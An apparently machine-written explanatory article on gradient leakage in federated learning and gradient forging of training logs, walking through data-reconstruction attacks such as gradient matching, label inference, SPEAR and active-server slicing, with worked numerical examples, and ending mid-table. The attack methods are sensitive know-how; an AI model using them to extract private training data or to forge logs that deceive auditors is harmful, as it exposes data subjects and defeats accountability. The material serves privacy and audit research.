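# Gradient leakage and gradient forging: can different training data produce the same gradient?

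## Gradients, federated learning and training logs

Gradient leakage is the recovery of private training data from a gradient, the list of numbers that a training program computes from data to adjust a machine-learning model. Gradient forging means replacing the data in a training record with other data that gives the same or almost the same gradient. Leakage threatens the privacy of people whose data goes into a model, and forging can lead auditors to accept a record that lists the wrong data. Both depend on how narrowly a gradient limits which data could have produced it.

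### One training step

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a row of a table, and produces an output. The loss is a number that measures how far the output is from the right answer, and training means changing the parameters to reduce the loss. The gradient is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to each parameter, computed on some data. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter alone increases slightly.

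Training programs rarely work from one example at a time. They take a batch, which is a group of examples, compute the gradient for each and average the results. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, then applies this update rule:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × average gradient

The learning rate is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. The minus sign is there because the gradient points in the direction that increases the loss.

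A model with two parameters, w and b, is enough to show a training step. It predicts w·x + b from an input x, and its loss is half the squared error, where the error is the prediction minus the right answer. The gradient for one example has two entries: the error times x (for w) and the error (for b). The parameters start at w = 1 and b = 0, and the batch has two examples: x = 2 with right answer 1, and x = 1 with right answer 4. The model predicts 2 and 1, so the errors are 1 and −3 and the gradients are (2, 1) and (−3, −3). Their average is (−0.5, −1). With a learning rate of 0.1, the new parameters are w = 1.05 and b = 0.1, and the average loss on the batch falls from 2.5 to about 2.39.

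Anyone who saw the first example's gradient, (2, 1), could divide the first entry by the second to recover the input, x = 2. The same division on the average gradient gives 0.5, which is neither input. Averaging has mixed the two examples, and much of the research on leakage is about separating them again.

### The server in federated learning

In federated learning, the server holds gradients without the data that produced them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed this method, with phones in mind, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). The photos people take and the text they type, including passwords, are useful for training but too sensitive to collect. So the phones, called clients, keep their data and send the server only gradients or model updates. In each round, the server picks some clients and sends them the current model.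 Each client computes an update from its own data and returns it. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more examples, and applies the result to the shared model.

McMahan and colleagues described two versions of federated learning. In FedSGD, each client sends the gradient of one batch, which in their setup is all of its local data. In FedAvg, each client takes several training steps locally and sends the net change in the model's weights. A client with 600 examples that goes through them five times in batches of 10 takes 300 steps before reporting. FedAvg was meant to reduce communication, since phones have slow uploads and fast processors. In their experiments, it needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than SGD with a report after every step.

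The two versions give quite different information to someone trying to work backwards from an update. A FedSGD server receives a gradient and has the exact model at which the client computed it. A FedAvg server has only the client's starting and final models. Dividing the difference between them by the learning rate gives, in the example above, the sum of 300 gradients, and the client computed all but the first of these at intermediate models that never left the phone.

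McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never hold more information than the raw data and will generally hold much less, but they acknowledged that it can still reveal private data. A footnote in the same paper gives the example of a model whose input is a list of which words occur in a text. The parameters for absent words get a gradient of zero, so the non-zero entries reveal exactly which words the user typed. McMahan and colleagues expected the sum of many gradients from a dense image network to be harder to attack, "though attacks are still possible".

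How much a server can learn also depends on whether it is passive or active. A passive server, often called "honest-but-curious", follows the protocol and only reads the updates it receives. An active (or malicious) server also alters the model it sends out, choosing parameters that make it easier to recover client data from the returned updates. *ARES*, an active attack by Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), changes only the model's weights and biases, on the grounds that clients usually agree on the architecture in advance and would reject a strange one. They add that anyone who breaks into the server temporarily could mount the same attack. Active attacks extract more, but, as *TIGER* (2026) notes, they assume a stronger adversary, and clients who can audit the model may notice the changes.

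### The verifier of a training log

An auditor, or verifier, who wants to know how someone trained a model receives a training log. The log contains a sequence of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the parameters, and the batch that supposedly led from each checkpoint to the next. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced such logs as evidence that someone had done the work of training a model. Its logs also contain signatures of the data points and settings such as the learning rate and the choice of loss.

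Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) describe the check in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. The verifier loads one checkpoint, computes the gradient of the listed batch, applies the update rule, and measures the distance between the result and the next checkpoint in the log. A step passes if this distance is within a set tolerance, and a log is valid if every step passes. For the two-parameter model, a log that lists the checkpoint (1, 0), the batch above and the next checkpoint (1.05, 0.1) passes with a distance of zero.

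Recomputing an honest training step rarely gives exactly the same result, because computers round. The order in which a processor adds up a long list of numbers changes the last digits of the total, and *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the software may choose a different order on each run. The resulting difference is called the reproduction error, and the tolerance exists so that honest steps pass the check despite it. Most training runs have this error, but the company Gensyn eliminated it in *OPEN-1B* (2026) by fixing the order of every operation, so anyone can replay that run's steps bit for bit on ordinary hardware.

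A verifier cannot replace the log by retraining the model from scratch and comparing the end results, because two honest runs from different random starting points end at different and equally valid parameters. *SciCheck* (2026) makes this argument and relies instead on rechecking short stretches of a run from a fixed checkpoint and a fixed sequence of batches.

Thudi and colleagues point out that passing a step shows only that the next checkpoint is plausible given the listed batch. The verifier did not observe the training and does not know whether another batch would also have passed.

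### Two questions about one gradient

The server and the verifier have much the same information. Both know the parameters before a step, and both have the gradient or can work it out. The verifier can do this by dividing the difference between consecutive checkpoints by the learning rate. Gradient inversion is the problem of finding which data produced the gradient, while forging concerns whether other data could have produced it.

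A collision occurs when two different valid batches give exactly the same gradient at the same checkpoint. A batch is valid if it contains only data that could occur in training (for images, pixel values from 0 to 255 and a proper label). When there is a collision, neither an attacker nor an auditor can tell from the gradient alone which batch the trainer used. The small model has many collisions. At w = 1 and b = 0, the examples x = 0 with right answer 1 and x = 1 with right answer 2 have gradients (0, −1) and (−1, −1), and the average is (−0.5, −1) again. A server that received this gradient could not tell which of the two batches produced it, and a verifier would accept a log that listed either. Collisions are easy to arrange in this model because only two gradient entries have to match. In a modest network that McMahan and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits, a substitute batch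 would have to match 1,663,370 entries, one for each parameter.

If exactly one valid batch gives a certain gradient, nobody can forge that training step exactly, and the gradient determines the data in principle. Finding the data may still take more computing power than anyone has.

"With the gradient alone" matters because an attacker usually knows more than the gradient. An attacker who knows roughly what photographs look like can reject a candidate that looks like static, but this check doesn't work for tables of numbers. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe in *No More Guessing* that most attacks cannot certify that a reconstruction is right, since in real use the attacker has no original to compare it with. Their attack, which needs an active server, adds a mathematical test that a recovered record comes from one example rather than a mixture.

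Whether different training data can produce the same gradient matters in lawsuits over what a model was trained on. Artists have sued AI companies for training on their work, and *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta, 2023) asks whether an algorithm could settle such a dispute beyond reasonable doubt. Its proposed answer relies on testing whether a training step is "collision-resistant", meaning that no two training samples give the same update at that step.

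### Why near-equality counts differently

An exact collision defeats the attacker and the auditor alike. Gradients that are merely close do not treat them equally.

An attacker can try to recover training data by searching for data whose gradient almost matches the observed one. The attack succeeds only if the data found also almost matches the original. Small errors in a picture do not matter much, as a slightly blurred face still identifies a person, but the attack fails if it finds a quite different picture with nearly the same gradient. In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) state the proposition that the more alike the gradients of different batches are at a given model, the harder it is to recover data by searching for a match. They therefore expect a well-trained model to be a harder target than an untrained one, since its gradients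 vary less from example to example.

A forger wants a quite different picture that gives nearly the same gradient. The verifier compares parameters, so any valid batch whose step lands within the tolerance will pass, whatever the data looks like. The forging error is the distance between the logged checkpoint and the one the substitute batch produces. Under plain SGD, it equals the gradient mismatch times the learning rate, so at a rate of 0.1, a mismatch of 0.01 moves the checkpoint by only 0.001.

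*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) gives a simple example in which close gradients don't imply close data. The input affects the gradient only through a term that shrinks towards zero as the input moves away from the origin, so two inputs can be arbitrarily far apart while their gradients differ by less than any given positive tolerance. If the verifier allows no tolerance, the forger needs different data that produces exactly the same gradient. Much of the disagreement about forging is about whether a verifier should require an exact match or allow some tolerance.

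### Membership inference and machine unlearning

The debate repeatedly draws on membership inference, a way to guess whether a given example was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) did this by training a second model to recognize how the first responds to data it was trained on. A correct guess can itself be a harm, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease.

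Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen examples from a trained model. People may demand this under the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu et al., 2025) distinguishes exact unlearning, which typically retrains the model without the examples, from approximate unlearning, which aims for a similar result with much less computation.

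A model's owner who faces a membership claim could answer with a forged log in which the disputed example never appears. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, call such a log a proof of repudiation. The owner could also use this log to claim to have unlearned the example, without having changed the model. Membership inference is weak evidence even without a forged log. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove*, argue that it cannot normally prove what a model was trained on, because nobody can measure how often the test would give a positive result for a model that had never seen the data.

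### Three views

On one view, gradients reveal the data used to compute them. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) wrote in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* that people had long believed gradients were safe to share, then recovered training images pixel by pixel and texts word-piece by word-piece. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) went further in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, recovering whole batches exactly, including labels, from a single round of FedSGD. Much of this requires only a passive server.

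A training step depends only on the mean gradient of a batch. Thudi and colleagues argue that different batches can therefore produce arbitrarily similar steps, and that a log may pass every check yet list data the trainer did not use. They conclude that neither the final parameters nor the sequence of checkpoints can prove that an example was absent from training.

Other researchers think that a verifier can catch substituted data. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) sets out conditions under which no other data can reproduce a training step exactly, and reports that every checkpoint sampled in its experiments met them. Suliman and colleagues let the verifier accept some error and find that existing forgeries produce far larger errors than honest recomputation does. Dixit and colleagues argue that the data points able to imitate a given gradient occupy so little of the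 space of possible data that a forger would have to use unusual ones, which statistical tests could detect.

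## The case that gradients reveal their data: reconstruction by gradient matching

An image-recognition network usually has far more parameters than a picture has pixels. The digit-reading network of McMahan and colleagues, for example, has more than 2,000 parameters for each of a digit's 784 pixels. The gradient of one picture is therefore a much longer list of numbers than the picture, so it is plausible that someone could reconstruct the picture from its gradient. In 2019 Zhu and colleagues did this with a search that later papers call gradient matching. They describe its results as "the exact original training samples instead of synthetic look-alike alternatives". Earlier attacks had recovered less, such as the words in a text without their order, or pictures that only resembled the training images.

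### Searching for data with the right gradient

A passive server already has everything the attack needs. The attack has five steps:

1. Fill a dummy input and a dummy label with random numbers.
2. Compute the gradient of the dummy example at the current parameters.
3. Measure the squared distance between this gradient and the observed one.
4. Work out how that distance changes with each number in the dummy example, and shift the numbers slightly in the direction that reduces it.
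5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the distance no longer falls.

Ordinary training keeps the data fixed and adjusts the parameters. This attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the data. In symbols, the attacker looks for

the x′ and y′ that minimise ‖∇W′ − ∇W‖²

where x′ and y′ are the dummy input and label, ∇W is the observed gradient, and ∇W′ is the gradient of the dummy example.

The two-parameter model from the previous section illustrates the search. The private example is x = 2 with right answer 1, and its gradient is (2, 1). The dummy starts at x = 1 with right answer 0.5. Its gradient is (0.5, 0.5), so the squared distance between the two gradients is 2.5. With a step size of 0.05, one adjustment moves the dummy to x = 1.275 with right answer 0.3, and the squared distance falls to 0.57. After three adjustments, the squared distance is 0.09 and the dummy is at about x = 1.48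 with right answer 0.20. Getting close to the true values takes hundreds more adjustments.

Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on images of handwritten digits, house numbers, small photographs and faces. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the mean squared error of their reconstructions was below 0.03 on all four sets, compared with more than 0.2 for an earlier attack. They also recovered text from BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. Because the search works by making small changes to numbers, they ran it on embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside the model, and then looked up the nearest word to each. Within 30 rounds of adjustment, they had recovered nearly all of three sentences from a conference website.

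The conditions of these experiments favoured the attacker. The networks had random parameters, as at the start of training. Step 4 also requires a second derivative, the derivative of a gradient, so Zhu and colleagues made their image network smooth. They replaced its ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input and have a kink at zero, with smooth sigmoid units, and removed the strides, which make a network skip positions in the image.

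A batch of eight examples has 40,320 possible orderings, all with the same average gradient, and the search converged very slowly when it adjusted all the examples at once. Adjusting one example at a time fixed the slow convergence for batches of up to eight small images, although larger batches took more rounds.

### Reading the label and comparing directions

*iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) found that the original search recovered the right label 89.9% of the time on handwritten digits and 79.1% on faces. It also showed that an attacker can read the label off the gradient without searching. A classifier gives each class a score and turns the scores into probabilities. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to a class's score is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is the right one. The derivative is therefore negative for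 the right class and positive for every other class.

The server receives the gradient of the last layer's weights rather than these derivatives. For each class, that gradient is the class's derivative multiplied by the outputs of the previous layer. ReLU and sigmoid outputs are never negative, so only the true label's gradient has negative entries. Picking the class with negative entries gave the right label in all 1,000 runs on each of three datasets. Once the label is known, the search only has to find the input. Zhao and colleagues could apply this rule only to the gradient of a single example.

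The next difficulty was realistic networks. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, argued that the length of a gradient mostly reflects how well the model already handles the example, while its direction has the information about the content. They therefore replaced the squared distance with one that ignores length:

1 − cosine similarity of the two gradients + α × total variation of the image

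Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so this term favours smooth pictures over noisy ones, and α sets its weight. A term like this, which favours some candidates regardless of their gradients, is called a prior.

They measured quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. Each 10 dB increase means a tenfold reduction in mean squared error. On small photographs, the older search reached 46 dB against the smooth, untrained network it was designed for, while the new one reached only 18 dB. Against a trained ResNet, a standard image network with ReLU units, the older search fell to 6.9 dB and the new one reached 14 dB.

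The total variation prior contributed little to this result. In a separate test on another trained ResNet, removing the prior lowered PSNR only from 20.1 to 20.0 dB. Going back to squared distance lowered it to 15.1 dB, and going back to the older search algorithm lowered it to 5.1 dB. Much of the earlier failure on realistic networks therefore came from the search, not from a lack of information in the gradient.

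Geiping and colleagues also recovered recognisable pictures from the gradients of single full-size photographs in a trained 152-layer network. The amount of leakage varied greatly between photographs. Two pictures of tench, a fish, came out clearly, but the reconstruction of a black swan showed almost nothing usable. Most reconstructions from the averaged gradient of 100 small images were unrecognisable, but a few showed their subject clearly.

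### Whole batches and agreement between runs

Yin, Mallya and colleagues (2021), in *See through Gradients*, attacked batches of 8 to 48 photographs, each 224 pixels square, in a trained 50-layer network. Their method, GradInversion, first recovers the labels. Averaging over a batch can hide the negative entries that reveal a label, but these tend to be much larger in magnitude than the positive ones, so they usually remain visible. For a batch of K images, the method picks the K classes with the lowest entries. This found about 98% of the labels in batches of 96 when no label occurred twice.

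Two additions to the search help reconstruct images. The first is a prior based on batch normalisation, a common network component that rescales each layer's values using their mean and variance over the batch. The search penalises candidate batches whose means and variances differ from known ones. The second addition combines several searches. When Yin and colleagues repeated a search from different random starts, each run produced the right kind of object, but in a slightly different place and with different details. They therefore ran eight searches together, aligned the resulting images, averaged them, and penalised each run for differing from the average.

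They compared the methods on batches of eight photographs. LPIPS, in the last column of the table, estimates how different two images look to a person, so lower is better.

| Reconstruction | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, the starting point | 9.96 | 1.351 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 10.25 | 1.319 |
| Geiping and colleagues | 11.70 | 0.749 |
| Yin and colleagues, with the whole dataset's means and variances | 11.24 | 0.633 |
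| Yin and colleagues, with the batch's own means and variances | 12.93 | 0.484 |

The best result depends on the client sending the means and variances of its batch along with the gradient, as some federated systems require. Without those statistics, GradInversion's images look more like the originals than those of Geiping and colleagues but are less accurate pixel by pixel. Even 12.93 dB corresponds to a typical pixel error of more than a fifth of the full brightness range.

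Such an image can still identify someone. Yin and colleagues searched the original dataset for the picture most similar to each reconstruction from batches of 48. In about 28% of cases, the closest match was the photograph the client had used. The share nearly doubled for batches of the images with the largest gradient in each class, so an average over random images understates the risk for some of them.

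### Generative models as priors

Smoothness is a weak description of what photographs look like. A generative model captures much more, because it has learned to produce new images like those in its training set. It turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. One such model makes a small image of 3,072 pixel values from only 100 numbers. An attacker who searches over latent codes instead of pixels therefore has far fewer numbers to find, and every candidate looks like a photograph.

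In *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2021) argue that a gradient often contains too little information to determine the data, so they use an image generator to help. Their attack first searches for the latent code whose image gives the gradient closest to the observed one. No generator can produce every photograph exactly, so the attack then keeps the code fixed and adjusts the generator's parameters to improve the match. On batches of four images, 64 pixels square, the method of Geiping and colleagues reached 13.8 dB, the latent search alone reached 14.3 dB, and both stages together reached 15.6 dB. Reconstructions from batches of 32 with the generator were about as good as those from batches of four without it.

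The generator has to suit the data. When Jeon and colleagues tried to recover faces with a generator trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, the latent search failed completely. They also showed that an attacker without a suitable generator could train one from the gradients that clients send over several rounds.

Work in 2025 turned to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *GUIDE* (2025) uses one to clean up the output of an existing attack instead of generating an image from scratch. It criticises an earlier diffusion attack for testing only gradients of single images, which real systems rarely send. *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) uses gradients to which clients have added noise to guide a diffusion model. It argues against fine-tuning a diffusion model for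 the attack, because this takes a lot of computation, depends on knowing what the target data look like, and offers no guidance for pixel-level detail.

Guo and colleagues compared the main approaches in 2025 and rated them less highly than their inventors had. They call direct gradient matching the most practical attack, because it needs no generator and no cooperation from the client, but they found its results unsatisfactory. Their experiments also contradict Geiping and colleagues' finding that deeper networks offer little protection. Using essentially the same attack, Guo and colleagues got worse results from a single image in a 50-layer network than from a batch of 64 in an 18-layer one. They think the search gets stuck more easily in complicated networks. Attacks that search only over latent codes produced much better-looking pictures, but they classify these as images similar in meaning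 to the originals, not as recoveries of them.

### When the wrong data match

Even in the two-parameter model, a close gradient match does not guarantee that the dummy data is close to the true data. Three adjustments removed 96% of the squared gradient distance, but the dummy input was still a quarter below its true value.

The two-parameter search finds the true example because only one example has the gradient (2, 1) at those parameters. In larger models, a gradient is not guaranteed to identify a single example. *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching* (Chen and Campbell, 2022) describes the map from an image to its gradient as "far from being injective in general", which means that different images can share a gradient. The clearest case is a model that fits several images perfectly, though training rarely gets that far in practice.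 Those images all have a gradient of zero, so, as Geiping and colleagues point out, nobody can tell them apart.

A bad reconstruction doesn't prove that several images fit the gradient, because the search may have missed the only one that does. Chen and Campbell compared attacks on small networks. On one network, the search of Zhu and colleagues ended with a mean squared error of about 2, while a method that solves equations layer by layer recovered the same images with an error of zero to four decimal places. In that case, the gradient did determine the image.

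Agreement between GradInversion's runs is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the method penalises each run for differing from the others. The runs will therefore tend to agree whether or not they are right. If independent searches from random starts all reached the same picture, that would be some reason to believe it. Yin and colleagues assume there is only one correct solution and treat differences between runs as search errors.

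Images with the same label are especially hard to separate. Guo and colleagues compared the gradient of one image with the average gradient of the batch that contained it. The cosine similarity was −0.03 when every image in the batch had a different label, and 0.95 when four images shared a label. A search that compares gradient directions could therefore come close to a match using one of those four images while recovering little of the other three.

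Priors make reconstructions look better, which makes errors harder to notice. A generator trained on faces will return a convincing face even when the gradient doesn't determine the features. A trained network can have a similar effect without a generator. Geiping and colleagues saw their reconstructions drift towards typical features of the class, so that a capercaillie, a large grouse, came out with bluer feathers than in the photograph. Such errors would matter little to an attacker who only wanted to know what kind of object was in a picture. But identifying a person's face, or showing that a particular photograph was in a batch, depends on the details that the prior supplies.

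The theory behind these attacks assumes a single solution, so it doesn't establish whether different data can produce the same gradient. Jeon and colleagues prove that the latent search ends near the true image if the generator is accurate and the true image is the only best match for the gradient. Guo and colleagues derive a bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of batch size times image size, but they assume that the gradient distance is bowl-shaped with one lowest point, which is not generally true of deep networks.

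### Transitions that could not have happened

Reinforcement learning clearly shows why different data can give the same gradient. An agent, such as a program that plays a video game, learns from transitions. Each transition consists of the state the agent was in (such as the picture on the screen), the action it took, the reward it received, and the state that followed. In federated reinforcement learning, the agents are the clients and their transitions are the private data. *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (He and Anle, 2025) tried to recover these transitions from gradients.

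The model in their attack is a value function Q, which estimates how much reward the agent will collect from a given state and action onwards. Its loss for one transition is

½ × (Q(state, action) − target)²

target = reward + discount × best value of the next state

The discount is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The gradient of this loss is the difference in the brackets multiplied by the gradient of Q(state, action). The reward and the next state affect the gradient only through the target, which is a single number. With a discount of 0.9, a reward of 1 followed by a state worth 10 gives a target of 10, and so does a reward of 5.5 followed by a state worth 5. If the state and action are the same, the two transitions have the same gradient. This remains true if the network has more parameters, because every entry of the gradient depends on the same target.

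Many of the matching transitions are impossible. The environment's dynamics determine how an action leads from one state to the next, and a reconstructed next state may be one the agent could never have reached. He and Anle call such results pseudo-solutions. When they applied earlier attacks to reinforcement learning, one reconstructed screen from the game Seaquest lacked the divers in the original. In a car-racing game, Yin and colleagues' method produced a high-quality image of the track that differed from the one the agent had seen.

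He and Anle respond by adding three penalties to the gradient distance. The first keeps the reconstructed state close to the average of known states, and the second keeps the reward within the range the environment allows. For the third, the attacker trains a separate model to predict the next state from a state and an action, and penalises reconstructions whose next state differs from the prediction. The attacker needs some real transitions in advance, about 0.3% as many as the training set contains.

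The proof shows that the penalties narrow the set of possible answers, but not that only the true transition remains. The third penalty addresses the ambiguity directly. If the environment is deterministic and the attacker's model of it is accurate, the state and action determine the next state, and the target then determines the reward. But in that case the next state comes from the attacker's model of the environment, since the gradient alone could not have singled it out.

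To test whether the penalties made the reconstructions more consistent, He and Anle ran the search from ten random starts for each gradient. The average distance between the reconstructed states fell from 0.284 to 0.108 in the game Breakout, but only from 0.134 to 0.108 for a simulated four-legged robot. Comparisons with the real transitions are better evidence, because pulling every run towards the same average state would reduce the scatter even if that average were wrong. In the games Pong and Qbert, adding the first penalty to the other two also brought the reconstructions closer to the real transitions. The PSNR of the reconstructed screens rose from about 40 dB to 46 dB in Pong and 51 dB in Qbert, and the share of correctly recovered actions rose from 85% to 93% in Pong and from 81% to 89% in Qbert. Larger batches remained difficult, and in Pong the attack frequently produced only noise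 when the batch contained more than three transitions.

The results depended on the quality of the prior. When He and Anle calculated the average state from only 500 samples, reconstructions were worse than without the penalty, probably because the inaccurate average led the search towards a wrong solution. The model of the environment also needed enough data. For a simulated two-legged robot, a model trained on 500 samples left the share of recovered actions at 77%, the same as without the model, and made the error in the reconstructed states almost four times as large. With 3,000 samples, the share rose to 88% and the error fell below its level without the model.

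## Exact recovery of batches and text from gradients

Analytic recovery attacks solve equations for the training data instead of searching for data that matches the gradient. When their conditions hold, these attacks recover the training data exactly, apart from rounding errors, and a few can also test whether a recovered example is genuine. They are the strongest evidence that gradients reveal their data. For images and tables, they rely on a simple property of fully connected layers, which many networks contain.

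### Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient

In a fully connected layer, every unit receives every input number. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and then adds one more parameter, the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Let c be the derivative of the loss with respect to z. Raising the bias slightly raises z by the same amount, so the gradient of the bias is c. Raising w₁ slightly raises z by x₁ times as much, so the gradient of w₁ is c·x₁, and the other weights follow the same pattern. This gives

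weight gradient ÷ bias gradient = (c·x₁, c·x₂, …) ÷ c = (x₁, x₂, …)

The attacker does not need to know c, because it cancels when the weight gradient is divided by the bias gradient. Suppose a client trains on one row of a table, (2, 5, 1), and c is −0.3 at some unit. That unit's weight gradient is (−0.6, −1.5, −0.3) and its bias gradient is −0.3, so dividing the first by the second returns (2, 5, 1). One unit with nonzero c is enough, whatever the rest of the network computes. Division recovered x = 2 in the two-parameter model for the same reason.

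In a batch, the examples' contributions add up before the attacker can divide. Suppose the batch also contains the row (4, 1, 3), with c = 0.1 at the same unit. The weight gradient is now (−0.2, −1.4, 0) and the bias gradient is −0.2, so the division gives (1, 7, 0). This is 1.5 times the first row minus 0.5 times the second. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, prove that the result is always a mixture of the examples with coefficients that add up to 1. The coefficients can be negative, which is why the 7 and the 0 lie outside the range of the two original rows. Each unit gives a different mixture of the same examples because c varies between units.

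ReLU units make the mixtures easier to separate. When z is negative, a small change in it leaves the unit's output at zero, so c is zero. Only examples that activate the unit (make z positive) contribute to its gradient. If only one example in the batch activates a unit, the division returns that example exactly, however large the batch is.

An example can be the only one in a batch to activate a unit only if it lies at an outer corner of the batch. A unit's weights and bias define a flat boundary in the space of inputs, called a hyperplane, and the unit is active on one side of it. If the inputs are single numbers, only the smallest and the largest can be alone on the active side. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi mention an earlier active attack that used 1,000 units with specially chosen weights and still recovered only about half of a batch of 100. To recover whole batches, an attacker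 has to separate mixtures of examples.

### Using zeros to undo the mixing

One way to separate them is to look at all the units together. Suppose a batch contains 20 photographs with 3,072 pixel values each, and the layer has 200 units. The weight gradient is a table with 200 rows and 3,072 columns, and each row is a mixture of the same 20 photographs. In matrix form,

G = C × X

where G is the observed gradient, X has one row for each photograph, and C contains the value of c for each unit and photograph. G has rank 20, meaning that 20 suitable rows are enough to build all the others. An attacker can usually read the batch size from this rank if the gradient contains no noise, as Bouros and Liavas point out.

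Standard linear algebra can split G into two matrices L and R with the same shapes as C and X. The split is not unique, because (LQ)(Q⁻¹R) also equals G for any invertible 20-by-20 matrix Q. Low rank therefore reduces the unknowns from 61,440 pixel values to the 400 entries of Q, but it doesn't determine those entries.

The zeros in C provide the missing information. With ReLU units, about half of C's entries are zero, and a wrong Q generally mixes the columns and fills in the zeros. The SPEAR attack, which Dimitrov and colleagues introduced in 2024, finds Q one column at a time by guessing. With a batch of 20, it picks 19 units at random and computes the combination of L's columns that is zero at all of them. If one photograph left all 19 units inactive, this combination is that photograph's column of C, up to a scale factor that the bias gradient later supplies. Each photograph activates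 about half the units, so the chance that a guess works for a given photograph is about 1 in 524,000. The chance halves with every photograph added to the batch, and SPEAR was already impractically slow at a batch size of 24.

*SPEAR++* (2025) replaces the guesses with a search for combinations whose entries have a small total size, which favours combinations with many zeros. It searches over one number per photograph instead of thousands of pixels. In tests on small photographs with a layer of 1,000 units, it recovered all 100 batches of 65 photographs, 41% of batches of 100 and none of 150. With 4,000 units, it recovered every batch of 150 and 7% of batches of 210, although a different search algorithm raised that 7% to 77%. The errors in successful reconstructions were far too small to see. Each layer width seems to have a maximum batch size, which grows slightly more slowly than the width.

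Both attacks check their answer by running the recovered photographs through the network. Each photograph should activate exactly the units where its column of C is nonzero. With 65 photographs and 1,000 units, there are 65,000 comparisons, so a wrong answer is unlikely to match them all.

The method needs independent examples and a batch no larger than either the number of units or the number of input values. The second limit rarely matters for photographs, but it restricts a table with a dozen columns to a dozen records per batch. The units must also output enough zeros. Bouros and Liavas note that the guarantees don't apply to activation functions that rarely output zero, although their proof about mixtures holds for any activation function.

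### Dividing the input space into slices

An active server can choose where the boundaries lie. In a 2025 attack, Diana and colleagues gave every unit in the first layer the same weights but a different bias, so the boundaries are parallel. Two neighbouring units are then active for the same examples, except those in the slice between their boundaries. Subtracting one unit's gradient from the other's leaves only the contribution of the examples in that slice. This works only if each example outside the slice contributes equally to both units' gradients, so the server has to control how the later layers pass signals on.

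An empty slice gives a difference of zero. After a division, a slice with one example gives that example, and a slice with two gives a mixture of them. The 2025 attack cannot distinguish a single example from a mixture, so it keeps splitting every slice that isn't empty, over several rounds of training, until the slices are thinner than a width the attacker has chosen. If two examples lie closer together than this width, the attack returns a mixture of them as if it were a single example. The attacker cannot know what width is safe without knowing the data.

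The verifiable attack that Diana and colleagues published in April 2026 adds a test for whether a slice contains only one record. In every round, the server draws new random weights for the last layer, which changes how strongly each record contributes to the gradient. If a slice contains only the record (1, 2), its contribution might be (0.3, 0.6) in one round and (−0.1, −0.2) in the next, but both lie on the same line through the origin. If the slice also contains (3, 1), the proportions of the two records change between rounds, so the total might be (0.9, 0.8) in one round and (1.3, 0.6) in the next, which don't lie on the same line through the origin.

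In the general test, the server divides a slice into thinner ones and checks whether the old slice's total is a weighted sum of the new totals. If it is, then under the proof's assumptions, every nonempty new slice contains exactly one record. The server can then stop dividing those slices and use its units elsewhere.

They tested the attack on 2,048 records from a census income dataset, using a network with 1,000 units in its first layer. The attack recovered all the records within 11 rounds and verified them in round 12. The older attack needed 20 rounds even when they gave it the ideal width. After four rounds, it had recovered almost 1,000 real records, more than the new attack had, but it had also produced about 430 false ones, and an attacker could not have told them apart. On housing records, which lie closer together, the new attack again recovered all the records in 11 rounds, while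 the older one with a badly chosen width never recovered more than about 1,000.

The attack works only if the client computes gradients on the same full dataset in every round. A hospital that takes part throughout training might do this, but a phone might take part only once.

### Recovering, subtracting and repeating

In September 2026, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi showed that a single round can be enough, even for a passive server. Once an attacker has recovered an example, it can compute that example's contribution to every unit's gradient and subtract it. If two examples activated a unit, this may leave only one example's contribution, and the attacker can recover that example by another division.

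A network with three ReLU units shows how this works. Each unit receives a single number x with a weight of 1, and the biases are −5, −2 and 0. The first unit is therefore active when x is above 5, the second when x is above 2, and the third when x is above 0. The network's prediction is the sum of the three outputs, and the loss is half the squared error. The batch contains x = 1 with right answer −5, x = 3 with right answer 7, and x = 6 with right answer 2. The average gradients are:

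| Unit | Examples that activate it | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Weight ÷ bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 18 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 and 6 | 15 | 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1, 3 and 6 | 17 | 4 | 4.25 |

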